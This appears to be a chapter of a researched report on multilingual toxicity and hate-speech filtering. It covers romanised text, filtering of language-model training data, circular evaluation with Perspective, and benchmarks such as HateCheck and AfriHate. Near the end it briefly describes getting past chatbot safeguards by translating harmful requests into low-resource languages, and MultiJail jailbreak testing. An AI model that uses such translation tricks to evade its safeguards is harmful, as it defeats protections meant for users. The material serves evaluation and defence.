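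In *BanTH*, Haider, Shifat and colleagues (2024) tried both on hate speech. They collected 37,350 romanised Bangla comments from YouTube, mostly from news and politics channels. Three native speakers labelled each comment, with an agreement of 0.71, and experts settled difficult cases. The team fine-tuned several models on 29,879 of the comments and prompted GPT-4o without examples. F1 scores are averages over hateful and non-hateful comments.

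| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, a multilingual model | 0.75 | 80.4% |
| mBERT, further pretrained on romanised Bangla | 0.77 | 82.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.77 | 81.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, further pretrained on romanised Bangla | 0.77 | 81.3% |
| CharBERT, a character-based model | 0.77 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o, original text | 0.70 | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, converting to standard Bangla first | 0.70 | 72.7% |
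| GPT-4o, translating into English first | 0.69 | 73.0% |

Conversion and translation did not help GPT-4o, and labelling every comment harmless would also have been right 73% of the time. When Haider and colleagues also asked the model to explain its answers, conversion and translation each raised the F1 score by less than half a percentage point. Translation sometimes removed the insult. For example, GPT-4o translated a remark that a woman came from a slum in India as "a girl from India Calcutta" and then classified it as not hateful. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may convert informal Bangla better.

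### Training on romanised text

Labelled examples in Latin letters seem to be the more reliable remedy. All the fine-tuned models in the table beat GPT-4o by at least five percentage points. Haider and colleagues also pretrained mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa further on 243,000 unlabelled romanised texts, but only mBERT improved. The main cost is therefore the labelling, for which they hired four annotators and two experts.

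Developers can produce romanised training text more cheaply by transliterating native-script text, as long as they vary the spelling. IndicLID's training data for language identification always used one spelling per word. Benton and colleagues instead picked spellings at random from the eight most likely for each word, and a simple, fast classifier then reached an F1 score of 0.85, up from 0.75. Adding romanised text from the web raised it to 0.88.

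Developers could apply the same method to comments labelled for toxicity in Devanagari or Bangla script. The resulting data would train a classifier to recognise "gunda" as a possible spelling of गंदा, but it would lack the slang and English phrases that people use when they chat in Latin letters.

A model's accuracy in one script is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests rather than detecting toxicity, includes 156 romanised or mixed texts. Fine-tuning raised a multilingual model's accuracy on these texts from 79.5% to 96.2%. A fine-tuned English model also reached 96.2% on them, but only 73.6% on texts in native scripts.

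### Reading characters and dropping language identification

Character-based models can handle unfamiliar spellings, but the evidence that they do better on romanised text is weak. CharBERT did no better than XLM-RoBERTa on the Bangla comments, and Perspective's byte-based model did only slightly better than mT5 on romanised Hindi.

Using a single model for all languages made a larger difference. Before December 2021, Perspective had a separate model for each language. Lees and colleagues compared that system with single multilingual models on comments with at least a quarter of their text in each of two languages. For the old system, they used the model for each comment's main language, or the English model if Perspective didn't support that language. The table gives AUCs for comments from Jigsaw's 2020 competition and from Perspective's own traffic.

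| System | Competition comments | Perspective's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each language | 0.752 | 0.716 |
| mT5, one model with a fixed vocabulary | 0.939 | 0.873 |
| New Perspective, one model that reads bytes | 0.945 | 0.902 |

Most of the gain came with mT5, so switching to bytes explains only a small part of it. Dropping language identification can't explain all of the rest, because the single models were also newer and were trained on more languages. The comments were mostly in English and other languages with Latin scripts. Lees and colleagues also selected them with a language identification program, which would have left out any mixed comments that it failed to recognise.

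A single model is easier to maintain, but a large one is slow. The new Perspective model typically took about 200 milliseconds per comment after its launch. A smaller version took 45 milliseconds in a test with 1,000 requests a second and had an AUC of 0.876 on the mixed comments from Perspective's traffic.

Beniwal and colleagues decided against a single model for UnityAI-Guard because a word can be neutral in one Indian language and offensive in another. They report that some North Indian surnames may seem toxic to South Indian readers, and vice versa. A single model could learn to use the surrounding words to tell such cases apart, but a message may contain little more than the name.

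## What filters remove from the text that trains language models

Many developers also use word lists and classifiers to delete text containing slurs, threats or pornography before they train a language model. A model learns to write by predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and it can learn to produce such material if the text contains it.

Developers of language models usually start with a snapshot from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. Software extracts the text, identifies its language, drops duplicates and fragments, and then applies the toxicity filter. A developer who notices that the filter wrongly deleted a million pages would have to put them back and train the model again, whereas a moderator can restore a wrongly hidden comment in seconds.

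### One listed word deletes a page

The best-documented case is C4, a collection of English web text from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Its makers deleted every page that contained any entry from Shutterstock's list, which the company had written for search suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step.

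| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages in the snapshot | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the pages that remained. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of deletion and a 5,000-word article would have a 39% chance.

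Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

Among the identity terms they checked, mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest link with deletion. The team read a sample of 50 deleted pages with the words "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage. The rest of the sample was the kind of text C4's makers wanted to exclude.

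The team also estimated each page's dialect with Blodgett's model.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Part of this gap may arise because the word list and Blodgett's dialect model overlap. The list includes the n-word with a final -a, which the model probably treats as a sign of African American English (AAE), so that one word could cause a page to be both classified as AAE and deleted. The list explains only part of AAE's scarcity in C4. AAE pages make up 0.07% of the finished collection, and the deletion rate implies they would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

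### What developers do now

Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web text, and many developers have since chosen other methods. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data. The developers of Qwen and OLMo used toxicity classifiers, while Falcon's developers combined rules with a list of blocked websites. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mentioned no method. Few developers now publish both their filters and their data, so outsiders can't repeat the C4 audit on most current models.

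Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several existing filters on Common Crawl pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter would remove. The group of people they call "post-colonial" includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
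| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter, similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate of mentions of men. But the quality filters, which keep text that resembles a chosen source, removed far more mentions of every group, and more of men than of women. The quality filter is therefore also worth checking when a group is missing from training text.

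In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students which of 500 English web sentences they would delete. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a training filter had flagged. The team picked many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed about them, so the share is probably lower for flagged text in general.

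The same audit compared 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Shutterstock's list accounted for 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs accounted for a smaller share of the transgender sentences (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%), because it has no vocabulary associated with transgender people. The comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not deletion rates for all text.

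### What a model loses when a classifier filters its text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how filtering training data with a classifier affects models. They took a version of C4 made without the word-list rule, filtered it with Perspective at several thresholds, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each result. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

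| Text removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

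The last row shows an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text. The model trained on what remained was the best at recognising abuse and the worst at avoiding it. This matters for moderation because developers build guard models from language models. Most of the loss at the strictest threshold came from two test sets with deliberately difficult examples.

Filtering also leaves less text to learn from, which could explain the poorer answers. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small models, supports this. It reports that deleting all toxic sentences reduced social bias and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less.

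The losses don't fall evenly on all kinds of text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model on C4 and others on more strictly filtered subsets of it. The strictest filter kept only the 22% of pages that Perspective scored at 0.05 or less for toxicity. The researchers then had each model generate 25 continuations per harmless prompt. With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 17%. But the resulting model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained without that filter.

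Filtering the training text worsened the language model's predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. It also worsened them more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. Wikipedia biographies contain little abuse, so the filter had probably removed a lot of harmless text about these groups.

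Welbl and colleagues reduced toxic output without changing the training text. They let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one. This cut the 44% to 5%. But a developer who gives away a model can't make its users run such a check, so filtering the training text is still useful.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern after altering a finished model, GPT-2, rather than filtering its original training text. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One method of steering GPT-2 away from toxicity multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on AAE versions of the white-aligned tweets, so a difference in topic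 can't explain the gap. They trace the gap to biased toxicity labels, which can affect a model even if nobody deletes any pages.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and the tests were in English.

### Keeping some of the toxic text

Some researchers think developers should filter less. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic than the others at first, but less toxic once the researchers steered them away from abuse. A plausible reason is that the 4chan text gave the models a clearer representation of toxicity, which made them easier to steer.

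This argument applies only to developers who carry out that later step. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers of a competition for models trained on small text collections, announces a detoxified training set. Models trained on the earlier set had produced hate speech, which disrupted their conversations with a teacher model.

Filters could do less damage by deleting only part of a page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering individual tokens removed an unwanted ability with less harm to other abilities than deleting whole documents did. They tested this on medical knowledge, and toxicity may be harder to isolate because a harmless word can be part of an insult.

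Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, propose adding a content warning to mildly toxic passages and having a language model rewrite the worst ones. They work with historical books and newspapers, which are too scarce to discard freely. Rewriting preserves the amount of text but replaces the original author's words with a model's.

### The Apertus filter

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, an open Swiss language model trained on text in 1,811 languages. The toxicity filter for its training data covers nine of them: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The filter combines a multilingual encoder with a separate small classifier for each language. The team removed the 5% of pages with the highest toxicity scores in each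 of the nine languages.

Most of the labels came from Arnett and colleagues, who had Llama 3.1 rate old books and newspapers from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice. Only 15 passages had human ratings to check the method against. Violence was by far the most common problem, scoring above 0 in 36% of the passages used to train their own classifier.

Arnett and colleagues would leave alone most passages with a total score of 3 or less. The Apertus team counted any total above 0 as toxic because it had so few positive examples. Its classifiers may therefore rate a web page about a war as more toxic than one with insults too recent to appear in nineteenth-century newspapers. Arnett and colleagues' sources do not include Chinese, so for that language the team used comments labelled for sexuality-related toxicity. As a result, the Chinese classifier may be poor at finding racism.

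The filter also skipped code, mathematics and two English collections of educational pages, which the team considered already selective enough. One of these collections supplied all the ordinary English web text for the first 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens.

### What removing 5% means in each language

Removing the highest-scoring 5% of pages in each language avoids the calibration problem that made Perspective's German scores misleading, because raising every score in a language by the same amount doesn't change which pages are in its top 5%. The rule also limits how much text any language can lose.

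But equal deletion rates don't produce equal errors. The table uses three invented languages and assumes a perfect classifier, which ranks every toxic page above every harmless one.

| Toxic pages before filtering | Toxic pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Toxic pages after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 4.0% | 0% |
| 5% | All | None | 0% |
| 10% | Half | None | 5.3% |

In the first language, 80% of the deleted pages are harmless, while in the third, more than 5% of the remaining pages are toxic. Real classifiers do worse. For example, if the top 5% contained only 60% of the first language's toxic pages, 88% of the deleted pages would be harmless.

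The limit also applies to a language as a whole, not to each dialect separately. If 1% of a language's pages were in a dialect that the classifier scored too high, the filter could delete all of them and still stay within the 5% limit.

Developers could choose a better percentage for each language by having its speakers label a few hundred random pages, to estimate how many are toxic, and another sample near the cut-off, to see what the filter deletes. This is far less work than labelling enough text to train a classifier.

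### Languages with no filter

The other 1,802 languages in Apertus had no toxicity classifier of their own. For languages outside the 20 largest, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the text unchanged from FineWeb-2, a 2025 collection of non-English web pages. They explain that the amount of text drops quickly after the largest languages.

Even a modest cut is a serious loss for a language with little text in the training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 2.7 trillion English tokens in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, with 600,000 in Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. At the average length of a C4 page, the Javanese text amounts to about 1,400 pages.

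Without a filter, the text in these languages retains abuse as well as dialects, identity terms and reclaimed slurs. In such a small collection, one pornographic or hateful website can supply a noticeable share of the model's training text in the language. Apertus's later training, which prepares it to answer users, covers 149 languages, so more than 1,600 get neither a toxicity filter nor direct correction at that stage.

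Word lists can at least help developers inspect this text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search tool for training data and uses two collections of offensive words as test queries, one covering more than 137 languages. A speaker of the language can read the matching pages and decide whether the problem is one bad website or a common word with a second meaning. Deleting every matching page would repeat the mistake made in building C4, and there is far less text to spare here.

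### When Perspective filters the text and grades the model

Researchers have often used Perspective both to filter text and to evaluate the results, a practice that Hartmann and colleagues call circular in their review. Researchers have also used its scores as labels to train other classifiers, then tested those classifiers on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled.

Suppose Perspective gives harmless pages in African American English a toxicity score of 0.8, and a developer deletes them. The model trained on the remaining text rarely writes in the dialect. Perspective then rates the model's output as less toxic, so the deletion looks like a success. A model that had learned the dialect would get a worse score for using it harmlessly.

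Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective as their filter because it most closely matched their automatic evaluation, but they also asked people to rate the output. The raters confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity overall, but after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

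Perspective also scored this model's continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic than its continuations of white-aligned ones. The human raters saw no clear difference, but they judged only 100 samples of each.

The results of Longpre and colleagues are also partly circular. They used Perspective both to choose which text to delete and to measure the 52% fall in toxic output, so the true fall may be smaller. Filtering with the word list provides a partial check, since it didn't use Perspective to select pages and still reduced toxic output by 26%. The losses in recognising toxicity were measured against labels from other datasets, so the circularity doesn't explain them.

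The problem may continue after Perspective closes. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, as was the classifier that filtered OLMo's training text. A developer who filters with one and grades with the other may be using two classifiers that share many errors. Welbl and colleagues deliberately used a different classifier to filter their models' output, but they trained it on Civil Comments, another dataset that Jigsaw had published.

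## What multilingual benchmarks measure

Developers can avoid such shared errors by testing a filter on text that speakers of each language have labelled. Researchers call a fixed set of such texts a benchmark and use it to compare systems. How well the results predict performance on a live service depends largely on where the text came from. Some benchmark makers translate English examples, some ask native speakers to write new ones, and others collect real posts.

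Many multilingual benchmarks combine translations from English with text by native speakers. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Only two consist entirely of translations from English, and eight consist entirely of text by native speakers, including collected posts.

### Translated examples

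Translations let a tester give a filter the same message in many languages, so any difference in the results should come from the language and not the content. This only works if the translations are accurate. MultiJail, for example, contains 315 harmful English requests to chatbots, translated into nine other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, and found notable problems in 11% of them. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". If a filter correctly allowed that request, the tester would record a miss.

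Even accurate translations often miss local insults and informal language. Mustafa and Wu cite a study in which chatbots that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese.

To reduce these problems, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) had professional translators adapt the examples in *RTP-LX* instead of translating them literally. Translators could replace American references with local ones, such as George Washington with Toussaint Louverture for Haitian readers. The benchmark covers 28 languages, including English, and starts from 1,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of web sentences that researchers use to provoke abusive output.

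The team also added 50 to 100 prompts for each language other than English. These had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English and likely to produce answers that native speakers would find offensive. In Thai, for example, even a question about the role of a monarch can produce an answer that offends some readers.

Meta's Toxicity-200 word lists flagged an average of 24% of the toxic prompts, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. They flagged almost none of the harmless texts. They also flagged a smaller share of the culture-specific prompts than of the adapted ones. The evaluation may have used substring matching, since whole-word matching fails in Thai.

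The team then asked ten language models to rate the prompts. Llama Guard had the highest accuracy but the second-lowest agreement with the human raters after correcting for chance. The labels were so uneven that a model could achieve high accuracy by nearly always giving the same answer. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the human raters. On harmless text, false-positive rates ranged from almost zero to 40%. The models recognised violence and insults much better than bias or subtle slights, and agreed less with the human raters in languages with less data. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

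### Sentences by native speakers

Native speakers who write test cases can include insults and situations specific to their language. *Multilingual HateCheck* has 36,582 short test cases in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native-speaking experts started from the English HateCheck and adapted the idioms, slurs and targeted groups. The Hindi cases are written in Latin letters and include hate against lower-caste people.

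A multilingual encoder fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.85 on held-out posts from the same datasets, but only about 0.7 on the new tests in those languages. The table shows its accuracy on some of the tests in four languages.

| Test | Italian | Polish | Arabic | Hindi (romanised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation | 95% | 88% | 93% | 83% |
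| Hate expressed with a slur | 52% | 51% | 77% | 64% |
| Positive statements naming a group | 81% | 74% | 48% | 40% |
| Negated hate | 34% | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 38% | 61% | 10% | 17% |

The model flagged more than half of the Arabic and Hindi sentences that praised a group. It missed about half of the hateful sentences in Polish and Italian that contained slurs.

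Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, because the experts wrote different sentences for each. The tests also largely follow the English HateCheck, so they may miss problems specific to other languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six tests of multilingual text to 28 Hindi ones based on HateCheck, and every model in that study did very poorly on those six.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) combined translation with editing by native speakers. Language models drafted 655 HateCheck templates in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and two native translators per language corrected or rewrote them. Local experts used each country's laws to choose which groups to insert in the templates, such as people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Native speakers then checked 16,415 of the resulting sentences, and the team kept the 13,579 that were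 natural and clearly labelled. The table gives F1 scores for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gemma after fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
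| Llama 8B (Meta, open) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The eight weaker models were least accurate in Tagalog and the best four in Thai, although Ng and colleagues describe Tagalog as the language with the lowest accuracy. Fine-tuning on social media posts helped Gemma in every language but made some other models worse, especially in Indonesian.

Counter-speech and negated hate were again among the hardest tests. After fine-tuning, several models still did worse than chance on counter-speech.

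A second set of 19,802 sentences came directly from a language model asked to write casually. Reviewers checked 100 of these per language, and only 72% met all the requirements. On this set, o3 scored 3 to 8 points lower, but some of that drop may come from faulty labels. Neither set deliberately includes text that mixes languages, such as Tagalog and English, although such text is common online.

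### Real posts

Invented sentences lack much of the slang, odd spelling and background knowledge in real posts, so *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) uses tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 African languages: Algerian Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Moroccan Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Native speakers labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral.

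The team searched for tweets by keyword, account and location. To find more keywords, it asked social media influencers to have their followers submit insults anonymously. Some words were insults only in certain places. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. In a trial, most Hausa tweets were neutral, so annotators for Hausa and several other languages first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive.

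Because of this selection, about 59% of the collection's roughly 90,000 tweets are hateful or abusive by the published counts, compared with 0.7% that are hateful in HateDay's random sample. A filter will therefore seem more precise on this collection than on a live service.

Some groups of tweets are also too small to give reliable error rates. The Twi collection has only 180 neutral tweets, and the Zulu one has 147 hateful tweets. A developer who trains on some of these tweets has even fewer left for testing.

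Muhammad and colleagues found that classifiers' performance depended heavily on the language, and that multilingual models helped where data was scarce. Some of the differences may come from the labels, because annotator agreement ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu.

The quality of a benchmark's labels can affect its scores. In a competition that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system for Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with little digital text, had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best English system. The organisers attribute Bodo's higher score partly to the quality of its data. Agreement among the Bodo annotators was 0.63, compared with 0.37 for English.

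### Gaps in coverage

Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, only seven focus on low-resource languages. Eighteen don't account for dialects or code-switching, and two of the three that cover them systematically come from Singapore. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and also found a shortage, particularly for African languages.

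Only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measure false positives. In one of these, a defence that blocks statistically unusual text stopped 87% of harmless Bengali questions and 98% of harmless code-switched ones, but it would have looked excellent in a test with only harmful text.

An average score across languages can hide a very low score in one of them. On RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.79 in Singlish and 0.02 in Tamil, two languages that people use on the same services.

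Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as use of native text and involvement of local communities. These scores are only a rough guide. When the second author independently rated 12 of the benchmarks, the two agreed on only 51% of the scores, and they later tightened the definitions.

### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a comparison of five open systems on English HateCheck and the ten languages of Multilingual HateCheck. The systems were the HurtLex word list (without its most common words), a multilingual toxicity classifier, a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard.

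The comparison used 138 to 145 hateful sentences per language, all of them implicit hate, and 882 to 973 harmless sentences per language that resembled hate, such as counter-speech, negated hate, friendly swearing and neutral statements about groups. The guard models, which are slower, classified at least 418 of the harmless sentences in each language.

Each cell of the table gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

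| System | English | Arabic | Hindi (romanised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it flagged nothing in the romanised sentences. A tester who reported only false positives would conclude that the list works best for Hindi speakers, when it gives them no protection. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they missed more implicit hate there.

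Sabadin and colleagues compared AUCs with the accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators on the same sentences, to separate the effect of poor thresholds from a poor ability to tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that a person labels correctly. For a yes-or-no decision, balanced accuracy equals the AUC.

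| Language | Classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
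| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The word list gives no scores to rank, but its balanced accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 were reliably worse than the annotators. The four exceptions are PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

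The two larger guard models averaged 0.81 in nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the small one. In Arabic the average score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it didn't improve. A larger model can therefore raise the average while widening the gap between languages.

PolyGuard did poorly in both Hindi and Arabic even though its training data covers them. Its Hindi training text may have been mostly in Devanagari, but that wouldn't explain the Arabic result. Native annotators scored 0.86 and 0.92, so the sentences are readable. The toxicity classifier was the weakest of the four trained models in most languages but the best in romanised Hindi, with an AUC of only 0.64.

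The classifier was also badly calibrated across languages, with a typical score for harmless sentences of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

The high error rates do not predict how often these systems fail in practice. The test sentences are deliberately difficult, most were generated from templates, and some systems may have seen them in training. The guard models are meant mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Some of the classifier's "errors" may be correct under its own rule, because the sentences labelled harmless include swearing. The eleven languages all have plenty of digital text, so the comparison is little guide to languages with less, such as Tigrinya.

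Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest in their argument that filters should judge behaviour instead of vocabulary. All three have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations. They disclose this interest and have released their code and results. Their comparison shows that existing systems do badly, but it doesn't test whether a behaviour-based system would do better.

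### How chance widens the gap

Reports often compare a filter's scores in its best and worst languages. Even if the filter works equally well in every language, these scores will differ, because some samples happen to be harder than others and the comparison uses the two extremes.

Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10% in ten languages, and testers use 100 cases in each. The typical random variation in each measured rate is

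standard deviation = √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / number of cases)

which gives √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such results lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. A report could easily present this as 5% errors in the best language and 14% in the worst.

Sabadin and colleagues simulated the expected gap for different numbers of languages and cases, always with a true error rate of 10%. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

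| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Adding languages increases the smallest difference a benchmark can reliably detect, while quadrupling the number of cases only halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that performance is 10 points worse in one language than in the others, testers need about 200 cases per language. To detect a 5-point difference, they need about 800.

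These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless text, so a comparison of ten languages needs at least 4,000 cases in total. It needs more if many cases come from the same template, because a filter that fails on one of them will probably fail on the others. *Multilingual HateCheck* has only about 20 templates for implicit hate in each language, so the gap expected by chance is about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases.

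Testers can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce in their own data by shuffling the results among the languages many times and measuring the gap each time. Sabadin and colleagues did this with whole templates. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap in miss rates between English and romanised Hindi was 68.6 points, far above the 23.5 expected by chance. Its gap in false-positive rates was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected.

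PolyGuard's results had the same pattern, with a gap of 39.3 points in miss rates (12.7 expected) and 12.3 points in false-positive rates (12.6 expected). Its false-positive rates differ so little between languages that chance could explain why Arabic's is the highest. This weakens Sabadin and colleagues' claim that Arabic is the language in which PolyGuard flags the most harmless text and also misses unusually much hate.

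### Chatbots that are less safe in English

Research on chatbots suggests that English speakers don't always get the best protection. In a 2023 experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. In May 2026, however, Zhang and colleagues reported that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

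Zhang and colleagues tested a set of configurations, each a model with particular settings for how random its output is. They gave each configuration every MultiJail request ten times in each of the ten languages, and collected 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample.

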